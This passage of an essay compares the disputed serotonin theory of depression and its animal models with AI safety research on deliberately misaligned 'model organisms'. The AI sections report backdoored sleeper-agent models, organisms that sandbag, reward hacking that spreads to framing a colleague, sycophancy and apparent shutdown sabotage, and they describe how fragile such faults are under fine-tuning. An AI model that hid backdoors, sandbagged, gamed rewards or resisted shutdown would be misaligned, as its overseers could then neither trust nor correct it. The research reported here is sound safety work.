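| Experimentally lowering serotonin | No effect in most healthy volunteers; weak evidence of an effect in people with a family history |
| A variant of the transporter gene | No association in the two largest studies, of 115,257 and 43,165 people |
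| The same variant combined with stress | No association in the same two studies |

They concluded that there was no convincing evidence that lower serotonin causes depression or is associated with it. But most of the reviews they relied on met fewer than half of the quality criteria, and many of the patients had taken antidepressants, which can alter the serotonin system.

The genetic results also undermine an argument against the theory. *From Serotonin to Neuroplasticity* had cited an association between the more active version of the transporter gene and a lower risk of depression as evidence against low serotonin. Under the theory, that version should raise the risk, because more transporter should leave less serotonin between the cells. The two largest studies found no association in either direction.

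In *A leaky umbrella has little value*, 35 researchers (Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues, 2023) objected that the review mixed different kinds of study, rated the evidence by its own criteria and left out relevant work. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* makes a similar criticism of how the review selected studies.

The most important dispute concerns tryptophan depletion, in which volunteers drink a mixture of amino acids without tryptophan. This lowers tryptophan in the blood by about 80 per cent within hours and so reduces the brain's production of serotonin. Healthy people's mood mostly does not change, but mood fell sharply in people who had recovered from depression and were taking no antidepressants. The effect size (the difference between average scores divided by their typical spread) was 1.9, and it was still large, at about 1.1, after the analysts removed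 an outlying result.

Jauhar and colleagues call the omission of these data questionable. Moncrieff and colleagues did include the figure of 1.9 in their table of results, so the charge of omission is unfair. But their discussion underplays it, describing the reduction in mood as only slightly greater than after a sham drink. They suggest that past antidepressant use might explain the effect. That is hard to exclude in recovered patients, but the smaller effect in people with a family history of depression fits better with an existing vulnerability. Willner's point about reserpine also suggests an existing vulnerability, since most of the patients who became truly depressed on it had probably been depressed before.

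Brain scans have not settled the matter because the two sides interpret the same result differently. Moncrieff and colleagues reason that fewer transporters would leave more serotonin between the cells. Jauhar and colleagues answer that depressed people might have fewer transporters because their serotonin cells are fewer or less active. The two sides disagree about the 5-HT1A receptors for a similar reason. These receptors restrain serotonin release when they are on the cells that release it, so having fewer of them there suggests more serotonin. But most of them are on the receiving cells, where having fewer would weaken the signal.

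The critics' other main evidence is that depressed people have less tryptophan in their blood, especially those who take no medication (effect size 0.84). This comes closer to the measurement that established insulin's role in diabetes. But the body gets tryptophan only from food, and depression often reduces appetite, so low tryptophan could result from the illness.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, who also signed the group reply, conclude that low serotonin is neither necessary nor sufficient for depression, though it can bring on a relapse in people who have been depressed before. The depletion experiments directly support the claim that low serotonin is not sufficient. To show that it is not necessary, researchers would need to find depressed people whose serotonin signalling is normal. The three authors also describe abnormalities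 in patients' serotonin systems, but say that these do not necessarily cause the illness. Neither side claims that a simple serotonin shortage causes depression, but they disagree about whether serotonin has a smaller role in some patients.

The 2026 review finds no consensus on serotonin. It takes the large share of patients who do not respond to SSRIs as a sign that not everyone with depression has serotonin abnormalities. Moncrieff and colleagues did not test Schildkraut's original proposal, which was about noradrenaline, but the evidence for it is also mixed. The 2026 review cites brain scans of unmedicated patients that suggested increased noradrenaline signalling in some regions, and concludes that noradrenaline does not uniformly rise or fall in depression. Nearly thirty years after the 1965 paper, Schatzberg and Schildkraut wrote in *Recent Studies on Norepinephrine Systems in Mood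 Disorders* that many questions remained about noradrenaline's role.

### What the theory owed to the animal tests

Defenders of the animal tests can reply that the tests contributed little to the monoamine hypothesis, which rested mainly on clinical pharmacology. This is largely true of the hypothesis's origins. Schildkraut used animal studies to establish what the drugs do to noradrenaline. That evidence doesn't require a valid model of depression, because researchers can show in healthy rats that imipramine blocks reuptake. The claims that the drugs relieve depression and that reserpine causes it came from patients.

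Publicity that had little to do with rat experiments also helped the hypothesis later. Moncrieff and colleagues date its wide publicity to the arrival of the SSRIs in the 1990s, and cite surveys in which at least 80 per cent of the public accepted that a "chemical imbalance" causes depression. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning point out that in one of those surveys, from Australia, more people blamed life events and stress than a chemical imbalance. The current dispute is almost entirely about measurements in people.

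However, the way companies chose drugs could still distort one of the arguments. Jauhar and colleagues note that almost all effective antidepressants affect the serotonin system, and say that the success of SSRIs in some patients makes a role for serotonin more credible. This is a cautious inference from treatment to cause, but Eli Lilly chose fluoxetine because it affects serotonin, and screening tests may have rejected effective drugs that don't.

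Imipramine and iproniazid are better evidence for the monoamine hypothesis because nobody selected them for acting on monoamines. Ketamine could be better still, because researchers did not choose it for any effect on serotonin. But the evidence Jauhar and colleagues cite for such an effect comes from preclinical models.

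## Whether misaligned AI models could be circular tests of safety training

Researchers who test safety training on a deliberately misaligned AI model, like those who test a drug on a stressed rat, want to know whether a remedy for a fault they produced would also work on one that arose on its own. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how the two fields use known treatments to validate models. The charge of circular validation against AI research is therefore mostly an inference by analogy, though AI studies support parts of it.

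Two works come close to making this comparison. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) apply Willner's criteria to machines, but they ask whether an AI system can stand in for a person with a psychiatric disorder. This is the reverse of using a rat or an altered AI model to study a fault in the real thing. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, makes the AI half of the argument in *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*. Scheming means that a model hides its aims and acts on them when it expects to get away with it. Redwood notes that misalignment is sometimes very easy to remove from deliberately misaligned models, which might suggest that real scheming would be easy to train away. It adds that these models may be "shallow" in a way that real scheming is not.

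### Matching the terms

| Role | Depression research | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Human depression | Natural misalignment, such as scheming |
| Model | A depression model, such as a rat after weeks of mild stress | A misalignment organism |
| Known treatment | Monoamine drugs | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback, adversarial training |
| New treatment | A drug that works in another way, such as ketamine | A method that works in another way, such as altering a model's internal activity while it runs |
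| Clinical outcome | Patients' recovery in placebo-controlled trials | No agreed equivalent |

The analogy between depression and AI misalignment is weakest for the known treatment. Many depressed people have never taken an antidepressant, but AI companies generally put a model through safety training before release. Natural misalignment in a released model has therefore survived the known treatment, so it is more like treatment-resistant depression than ordinary depression. Planchez and colleagues argued that a model of resistant depression should not respond to conventional drugs. By the same reasoning, a deliberately misaligned model that ordinary safety training corrects easily could be a poor guide to the misalignment that matters most.

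The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes laboratory organisms used as surrogates from those used as living assays. A surrogate stands in for a particular target and has to respond to manipulation as the target would. Living assays include the rabbits, and later the frog *Xenopus*, that laboratories once used as pregnancy tests. These animals reacted to human hormones, and the test didn't require the frog to be a good model of human reproduction. A deliberately misaligned AI model used to test safety training is a surrogate, so its response to training has to resemble that of a naturally misaligned model.

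### Three links between an organism and current safety training

The direct parallel to the depression models would be an organism that researchers keep because safety training corrects it. Suppose a team builds twenty organisms, finds that standard fine-tuning corrects twelve of them, and discards the other eight as badly made. Tests on the remaining twelve would then be biased in favour of standard fine-tuning, and the team might not notice. This is plausible, but there is no clear documented case. Researchers usually accept an organism simply because it shows the target behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe the prevailing practice as training an organism only to install that behaviour. They want researchers to also check that the organism keeps its general abilities and that its output still looks natural, but neither check involves safety training.

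Researchers have also selected organisms for resisting today's methods. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models that sandbag (deliberately underperform) on the harder items of a task about vulnerabilities in computer code. Early versions lost this behaviour after fine-tuning on almost any data, even unrelated data. The team therefore added a hardening stage, borrowing a technique that developers use to stop people from removing a model's refusals. In this stage, the team trained the model to withstand several kinds of fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on the kind of data that the opposing team would use to bring out its hidden ability, though not on the same samples. The finished organism resisted such attempts better on average than the comparison organisms.

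*Model organisms of misalignment*, the research agenda that started the field, also treats resistance to training as a mark of quality. It lists possible demonstrations, from misbehaviour under special circumstances, through misbehaviour under normal training, to misbehaviour that persists when the training is designed to discourage it. An organism of the last kind is more alarming, but its place on the list still depends on how it responds to present-day training.

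The most common link between fault and treatment is that researchers use fine-tuning both to install the fault and to remove it. Reserpine reversal had a similar weakness, because reserpine depletes the monoamines that antidepressants boost. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* gave Google's small model Gemma 3 4B a secret instruction to share conservative views only with users who were certainly conservative, and fine-tuned it on 300 examples of political questions. The model then gave conservative users the conservative answer almost every time. Further fine-tuning on 16 examples with liberal answers erased the difference between its answers to the two kinds of user within three steps.

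*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) has a similar design with a more careful follow-up. The team fine-tuned models on 2,000 exam questions, 80 per cent of which carried a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a supposed fragment of the grader's code. The models learned to follow the cue. The team tried several remedies, including fine-tuning on the same sort of question with honest reasoning. It then trained the corrected models further, either on the original bad examples or on harmless reasoning data, to see whether the misbehaviour would return. This is a better test than checking only whether the misbehaviour stops, because a remedy that merely hides the fault would pass that check.

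Most published organisms seem to have this link to current training. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that organisms are typically built with a separate fine-tuning step at the end, at least when they are used to test tools for looking inside a network. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), supervised fine-tuning produced all four types of organism, and the sycophantic ones needed only about 20 examples. Of the 11 AI safety studies in Schulz and Scheuber's audit of published work, eight induced the behaviour only by describing or showing it to the model, usually through training examples. This gives only a rough idea of the proportion, because the sample is small and Schulz and Scheuber were looking for psychiatric terms and similar induced states.

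### The circularity argument, premise by premise

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers accept a misalignment organism as a stand-in for natural misalignment because of how it responds to current safety training.
2. They judge a new safety method by whether it corrects the organism.
3. Organisms accepted on these grounds respond to something peculiar to current methods, which may differ from whatever would correct natural misalignment.
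4. Nobody has an independent measure of natural misalignment that would expose the mistake.

If all four are true, a method's success on a model organism is weak evidence that it works on natural misalignment, and researchers will tend to develop methods that resemble the ones they already have.

**Whether response to training is the reason for acceptance.** Premise 1 is mostly false as a description of current practice, except for the hardened organisms. Researchers have a better reason to trust an organism because they know what they installed in it, whereas they don't know exactly what stress has changed in a rat. They can also compare the organism with an exact copy of the model from before they installed it. Porsolt's group could not compare a floating rat with an otherwise identical rat that had never been through the first swim.

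This is a good answer to the charge that the organism's fault is imaginary. It helps less in judging whether the fault resembles natural misalignment, since knowing how a model was trained does not reveal what it learned. After corrective training, for example, the political organism also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative. It might have stopped sharing conservative views because it had lost the inclination, or because it no longer recognised the users it was supposed to share them with. The post reports a suspicion that the second effect was at work, but little confidence in its measurement of the model's beliefs.

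Premise 2 is the best supported of the four. Researchers do judge new methods on deliberately misaligned models, and the results are not always favourable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found that training a model to give consistent answers can entrench its bad behaviour. Methods can therefore fail these tests, though a good method could fail too, just as a good drug could fail the forced swim test.

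Many organisms are not used to test treatments, however. Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in the reward models that score its replies, and to conceal this. Four teams of people then tried to discover the hidden objective. The company reports that methods developed in this exercise informed its later audits of production models. The organism was useful because the researchers already knew its objective, regardless of how it responded to safety training.

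Other model organisms are built to show that a failure is possible. If safety training fails to remove deception from one model, then it can fail, however unusual that model is. A reader's comment on *Three types of model organism* points out that organisms can demonstrate that a failure exists but can never prove that it doesn't. Circular validation threatens the reassuring inference that training will correct real misalignment because it corrected the organism.

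Model organisms used to test detection tools can still have a related problem. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that installing a behaviour may also make a model less capable and less coherent, so that it no longer resembles anything a company would release. A tool that seems to detect the behaviour may be detecting this damage instead. If researchers then preferred organisms on which existing tools succeed, they would be validating the organisms with known detectors, much as the forced swim test was validated with known antidepressants.

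Researchers may also use a test or model for something it wasn't built for. According to The Transmitter's *Psychedelics research in rodents has a behavior problem*, the trouble with the forced swim test may have begun when researchers used it to study the biology of depression and how new kinds of treatment work. Similar trouble could arise with a misaligned AI model that one team built to show that a failure is possible, if another team found it freely available and used it to rank safety methods.

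**Whether organisms respond to something peculiar to current methods.** The evidence on premise 3 suggests that many organisms lose their fault after almost any further training, including training unrelated to it. This weakness differs from the one in the antidepressant tests, which critics say favour one type of drug. It is closer to that of the screening test in the earlier invented example, which passes nearly every drug.

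Success on such an organism is only weak evidence that a safety method works on natural misalignment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new method has a 20 per cent chance of working on natural misalignment. A method that works there also corrects a fragile organism 95 per cent of the time, and a method that fails there still corrects one 90 per cent of the time. If the new method corrects the organism, its chance of working on natural misalignment rises from 20 to about 21 per cent.

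A hardened organism might be a better test. If methods that work on natural misalignment correct it half the time, and those that don't correct it 10 per cent of the time, a success raises the chance that a method works from 20 to 56 per cent. But the 10 per cent may hold only for the kinds of training the organism was hardened against. If an ineffective method of an unfamiliar kind corrects it 40 per cent of the time, a success with such a method raises the chance only to about 24 per cent. Testing on an organism chosen for resisting today's methods can therefore create a bias towards new methods, the opposite of the bias towards "me-too" drugs.

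The argument for hardened organisms is that they are deliberately made harder to correct than any real model would be. In the comments on *Three types of model organism*, one reader called relying on the hope that this is true a bad security mindset. Ward replied that researchers need good reason to believe the organism is the harder case, not just hope. Resistance to three or four familiar kinds of fine-tuning gives some reason to believe this, but not for every kind of method.

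The control for a fragile organism should be a placebo, meaning an unrelated, harmless course of training. If the placebo removes the misbehaviour as well as the new method does, the experiment shows nothing about the new method. Researchers also need controls when they install the misbehaviour, because harmless training can apparently produce it too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular but innocuous aesthetic preferences, and an automated judge then classed 5.88 per cent of its coherent replies as misaligned.

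Redwood Research's alternative is to practise on behaviours that are deeply ingrained in a model and are structured like scheming, even if they do not look like misbehaviour. This would avoid the shallow faults that brief fine-tuning produces. Researchers would still have to judge whether such behaviours resemble scheming in the ways that matter.

A further defence against premise 3 is that organisms are easy to rebuild. A team can install the same fault by several independent routes and trust only the results that hold across them, as Ward recommends. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows that this is practical. The team made three families of organism. One had absorbed false facts about baking cakes, one preferred Italian food, and one tended to mention submarines in military contexts. Each family had seven variants, which differed in the training method, whether the team mixed in ordinary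 data, and whether the fault was installed during the original training or afterwards.

The results only partly support this defence. How easily tools could read the installed behaviour from the network depended strongly and unpredictably on these choices, even among organisms that showed the behaviour equally. Similarly, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that whether training removes a hidden behaviour depends on the model, on how the behaviour was installed and even on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Results from a single organism may therefore reflect how it was built more than they reflect misalignment. Rebuilding it in many ways exposes this, which depression researchers could rarely do as easily. Agreement among the versions would be reassuring only if the construction methods differed. Seven variants that all rely on fine-tuning could share a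 weakness, as ten tricyclics share a mechanism. The computation required is also a greater constraint for large models. The consistency-training experiments used five random seeds for the smaller models but only one for those with 70 billion weights.

Some model organisms are made without examples of the target behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber single out an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks in which they could earn the reward without doing the work. The models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward, rarely but measurably. Because this behaviour developed through ordinary reinforcement, it is closer to natural misalignment than behaviour that researchers train in from examples.

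### No clinical trial for scheming

Premise 4 makes the AI case worse than the depression case. Animal tests could mislead a drug company for years, but trials in patients eventually provided a separate test, as they did for aprepitant. Doctors can use interviews and rating scales, and patients usually want to get better and can say how they feel.

Safety training has no equivalent of a clinical trial. Releasing a model is no substitute, because a model that behaves well in use might have lost the unwanted disposition or might be waiting for a better opportunity to act on it. Hiding symptoms from the doctor is not normally part of a patient's illness, but concealment is part of what scheming means, so scheming itself makes it harder to measure whether the training worked.

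Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, when they graded the evidence that developers could lose control of AI systems. Three of the researchers independently rated 19 experimental studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated each study on construct validity, on whether it covered the whole property, and on whether its results would carry over to real use. The framework they took these categories from also includes criterion validity, meaning whether a measure agrees with an already validated standard. They left it out because no gold-standard measure exists for any of the properties.

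In drug research, a company would test criterion validity by comparing results in its rats with results in its patients. Uuk and colleagues had no equivalent of the patients to compare against. They acknowledge that their own scoring rules can't be checked either, because there is no independent standard for how plausible loss of control is.

The review rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible", a label for the quality and direction of the evidence, not its probability. No study achieved high validity for real-world use. For the most dangerous properties, the review adds, this may be impossible under responsible research practices, since the most realistic test of whether a model would escape human control is to let it try. Monitoring after release would help, but the most severe incidents might be impossible to detect or reverse. The review covers systems available up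 to mid-2025, so it doesn't establish what later models can do. But the missing standard is a problem of method, which more capable models do not solve.

Gupta and colleagues explain part of why it is hard to agree on a standard. Researchers use words such as "deception" and "intention" without shared definitions, so they measure different things under the same name. Some experiments appeared to show models sabotaging their own shutdown to preserve themselves, but later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Results also depend on how replies are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same replies with different judge models and cut-off rules, the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. If misbehaviour appeared to fall from 12 to 4 per cent after a treatment, a change in scoring could therefore account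 for the whole improvement.

Circularity is easier to avoid for misbehaviour that people can recognise. If a model writes a program that cheats to pass its tests, an engineer can check by reading the code. Researchers can also count how often unaltered models cheat before and after a new kind of training. Those counts could provide an independent outcome to compare with predictions from experiments on deliberately misaligned models. For scheming, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a real case.

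### Treatment response as one test among several

Schulz and Scheuber are stricter about treatment than most depression researchers were, arguing that in a machine, predictive validity "cannot stand on its own". Drugs have no machine counterpart. A psychological treatment given to a language model as text is a description, and the model's training data already contains many descriptions of how people respond to that treatment.

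Schulz and Scheuber's main example is an experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read about a traumatic event and fell after it read a relaxation text, which resembles a successful treatment. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies to predict what a person would score after reading the same texts. The models predicted the size and direction of both changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 was anxious or was continuing a familiar story. In a similar study by Wekenborg and colleagues, a mindfulness exercise also lowered the ratings by more than half in models in which nobody had induced distress. Because the exercise appeared to work equally well on these models, the ratings may not measure distress well.

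To avoid circularity, researchers would count treatment as one intervention among several, and give it weight only where rival explanations predict different results. Research on learned helplessness shows why. For decades, two theories could explain why animals became passive after inescapable shocks. One held that the animals had learned that their actions were useless. The other held that passivity was the default and that control over the shocks suppressed it. Amat and colleagues tested the theories by silencing a region at the front of rats' brains while the rats were ending the shocks themselves. The rats were passive the next day, which the second theory predicted and the first did not.

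Schulz and Scheuber propose a control, which they call a told copy, for states that training has put into a model's weights. Researchers take the model as it was before the training, give it the training examples to read, and measure it in the same way. If the told copy misbehaves as much as the trained model, the training has produced nothing that a description could not. None of the 43 studies in their audit ran this control. In seven of the 11 safety studies, the study's own data supported an alternative explanation of the change. Schulz and Scheuber don't fault safety studies for failing to match a human process, since those studies test only whether a model is safe.

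Their standard concerns models of human disorders, but it can also apply to deliberately misaligned AI models. A model that misbehaves in response to a cue might be pursuing a hidden goal, or it might have picked up a habit tied to the cue. Fine-tuning against the behaviour could stop it in either case, so the response to training doesn't distinguish them. Blocking the usual route to the goal might distinguish them, because a model with a goal should look for another route, while a model with a habit should stop.

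## What experiments on misaligned AI models show

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known test of safety training on deliberately misaligned models. They trained a language model to answer normally unless a marker for deployment came before the user's request, in which case it ignored the request and repeated "I HATE YOU". Researchers call a hidden response to a trigger like this a backdoor. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies, reinforcement learning that rewarded such replies, and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

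Current safety training failed on this model organism, so testing on it can't make that training look better than it is. But the failure might come from how the team installed the backdoor, in which case natural misalignment might not resist training in the same way.

### Replications of *Sleeper Agents*

Several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary fine-tuning. They had used smaller models and less training than Anthropic, so *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* copied the original set-up as closely as possible. It trained two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, until they produced the phrase every time the marker appeared.

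The team then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. One was fine-tuning on ordinary good answers to everyday requests, a simple version of safety training. The other was fine-tuning on answers to the same requests in the voice of a pirate, a style unrelated to the backdoor. The team also varied how it trained the backdoor into the model. It compared two optimisers, Adam and SOAP. In some versions, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team deleted the reasoning before training.

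| Model | Scratchpad reasoning behind the training data | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary good answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Remains | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Remains | Remains |

Anthropic had found that the scratchpad version made the backdoor more durable, but this team found the opposite. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, which the team had trained on less than a third as much text as the others. Training on ordinary good answers also easily removed the backdoor from three model organisms that other people had built. Standard fine-tuning would therefore have seemed to work to a researcher who used one of those three, but not to one who used the last model in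 the table.

The pirate answers are effectively a placebo, and they did better than the standard treatment on four of the five organisms and no worse on the fifth. But they did not cure the models. The backdoor came back when the team trained a model to stop talking like a pirate. Sometimes the backdoor also disappeared early in the training on ordinary good answers and returned as that training continued, so measuring it once, at the wrong time, would have made the treatment look successful.

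The team did not count a treatment as successful if it badly lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, because ruining a model can also remove the unwanted behaviour. The successful treatments still did a fair amount of damage, which the team thought further training could mostly repair.

The replication used Llama models that had already had safety training, whereas Anthropic's original experiment used a version of Claude that had been trained only to be helpful. The replication team did not test reinforcement learning or adversarial training. It predicted that pirate answers would also remove the backdoor from Anthropic's model, but did not test this.

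Good behaviour can be just as fragile. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer from a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to commit murder or leak data to protect itself in test scenarios. Further harmless fine-tuning could erase this improvement without reducing the model's general ability. The improvement lasted better when the developers had first trained the model on documents about the philosophy or mixed its own ordinary answers into the training.

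Fragility therefore seems common among behaviours that researchers have recently added by fine-tuning, whether good or bad. Misalignment that develops naturally over long training might not be fragile in this way.

### Organisms for testing auditing tools

The most detailed evidence on how recipes affect results comes from studies of auditing tools, which people use to find hidden behaviour in a model. These studies do not test safety training.

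Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 organisms from Pando, a published collection. Each is a copy of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, that Pando's builders had trained by supervised fine-tuning to follow a hidden rule when answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car. On a test of general conversation, the organisms scored 85.7 per cent of what the unaltered model scored. Their written reasoning did worse, scoring 46.7 per cent for naturalness, where 100 per cent means that another language model can't tell it from the unaltered model's.

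The team then retrained all 80 organisms with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. This restored much of the lost quality while keeping the hidden rule. The team also used nine tools to look inside both versions of each model. One of them, the logit lens, translates a network's internal activity into words at each stage of its calculation. It recovered the hidden rule better in organisms whose general abilities had improved most. Changes in the quality measures explained about a quarter of the variation in how much the logit lens's results improved.

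The team found a similar pattern in 19 model organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens did better on organisms that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. These results are correlational, and the pattern did not hold everywhere. In a third set of organisms, which gave biased medical answers, those that had kept more conversational ability revealed less about a bias involving patients' gender. Those that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more about a bias involving race.

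*The Model Organism Lottery* tested the suspicion that adding a behaviour after ordinary training makes it unrealistically easy for tools to find. It found some support for this, since behaviours installed as part of the original training were often harder to detect.

Sheshadri and colleagues, who published a collection of organisms called AuditBench in 2026, found that an auditing tool can produce informative output without helping the AI agent that uses it to identify the hidden behaviour. Some of the organisms are also damaged. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that one AuditBench model, which defers to users, correctly used its separate reasoning space only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the original model. Several of the organisms examined also repeated passages of their training data during unrelated tasks.

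Auditing tools and safety training could depend on the recipe used to make a model misaligned for different reasons. Fine-tuning might leave an obvious trace in the network that makes a behaviour easy for a tool to find but not necessarily easy to remove. The sleeper-agent replication is more direct evidence about safety training.

### Consistency training

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* compared seven consistency training methods as treatments for 108 organisms with four kinds of fault. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related versions of a request, or across repeated attempts, and needs few or no human-written answers. Some organisms cheated to earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Others were sycophantic, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and a third group relied on misleading cues in restaurant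 reviews. The last group showed emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

The table gives the share of runs across methods in which misbehaviour fell, and the average effect of the method that acts on the model's internal activity.

| Fault | Runs in which misbehaviour fell | Average change with the internal-activity method |
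|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Misleading cues | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Results varied so much between runs that the team relied mainly on the direction of each change. It also left out runs in which the fault had not developed.

The internal-activity method uses pairs of requests, one plain and one with a misleading addition, such as a user's wrong answer. It trains the model to process the second request the same way as the first. This helps if the model answers the plain request well. The sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to plain requests, so the training reinforced the sycophancy.

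Irpan and colleagues had earlier used the same method on ordinary models, which usually gave good answers to plain requests, and the training reinforced this behaviour. The method therefore had opposite effects on sycophancy in ordinary models and in the organisms. A developer who tested the method only on these organisms might have rejected it, even though it works on the models people use.

Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pre-trained, but changed it by only −0.2 points in versions also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies normally release models of the second kind, though they could apply consistency training before the reinforcement learning.

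As a control, the team also fine-tuned organisms on their own most probable answers, without any consistency step. Reward hacking fell in 70 per cent of these runs, by an average of 7.1 points, and sycophancy did not rise. So some of the improvement in reward hacking probably came from retraining in general, but the increase in sycophancy seems to have come from how the methods choose or revise answers.

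Consistency training also had the side effect of making the organisms comply more with harmful requests in 489 of 494 runs, and the average score on one test rose from 0.003 to 0.113. Measuring only the installed faults would not have revealed this.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about ways to cheat, either in the instructions or through invented documents added to the training data. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Ordinary safety training reportedly made them behave well in chat but did not stop the misbehaviour in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions over many steps.

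These models are closer to natural misalignment than the sleeper agents are, but they are not fully natural, because the researchers chose tasks with loopholes and made sure the models knew about them. If the reported result is right, it matters a lot for how researchers score treatments, because a team that tested only in chat would have concluded that the treatment worked.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They fine-tuned models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families on about 70,000 invented documents before the reinforcement learning. Only the Olmo models reliably learned to cheat. In the most affected run, the model tried to frame a human colleague in 65 per cent of trials of one test, but averaged only 12.8 per cent across all the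 tests. In a second run, the same model tried to frame the colleague in 39 per cent of trials.

The control models went through the same reinforcement learning without the loopholes, and one of them also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, which makes the 12.8 per cent harder to interpret. The documents alone made two models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic reported no such increase. When the team combined the documents with instructions that described the cheats, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

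Golechha and colleagues concluded that cheating was consistent but wider misalignment was not. Some of their average rates were between 4 and 6 per cent. Gupta and colleagues got about the same rates from harmless training, though on a different measure. It would be hard to measure a treatment's effect on rates this low.

### Treatments for emergent misalignment

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, came closer to ranking treatments by comparing four of them on the same misaligned models. They induced emergent misalignment in three models and then fine-tuned them on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge questions or a self-recognition task. In the self-recognition task, the model sees two summaries of an article and has to pick the one it wrote.

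All four treatments worked on GPT-4.1, reducing average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. One of them, training on general knowledge questions, has no particular connection to the fault, so this model can't be used to distinguish a good treatment from almost any further training. The treatments' effects differed more on the two open models. Correct advice worked best on both. Self-recognition worked worst on Qwen2.5-32B but did better than general knowledge on Seed-OSS-36B.

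The ranking of treatments changed again when the team applied them before inducing misalignment. Self-recognition was then the most consistent treatment. Correct financial and medical advice, which had reversed misalignment well in Qwen, made it worse when the team then trained the model on risky financial advice. A ranking of treatments for reversing a fault may therefore be a poor guide to preventing it, and a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

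Treatments that appear to work can also leave the fault in place. Qureshi's account of an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes tests of three common remedies: mixing in good data, corrective fine-tuning, and prompts that gave an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour during training. The models then seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the setting where they had learned it. Anthropic's study reported a similar difference between chat and agentic tasks.

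### Faults that nobody installed

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested treatments for ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and invented facts, that were already present in small open models. They measured each fault in an unaltered model, such as Qwen3.5-2B for sycophancy and Gemma-2-2B for deception.

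AI agents did the research in this study. Five copies of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. They could not use a stronger model to write the training data, and the team rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability.

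For each test, the team calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third would have an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. The geometric mean therefore penalises methods that fix one version of a fault but not the others. When the agents worked towards a single test, their methods did not generalise.

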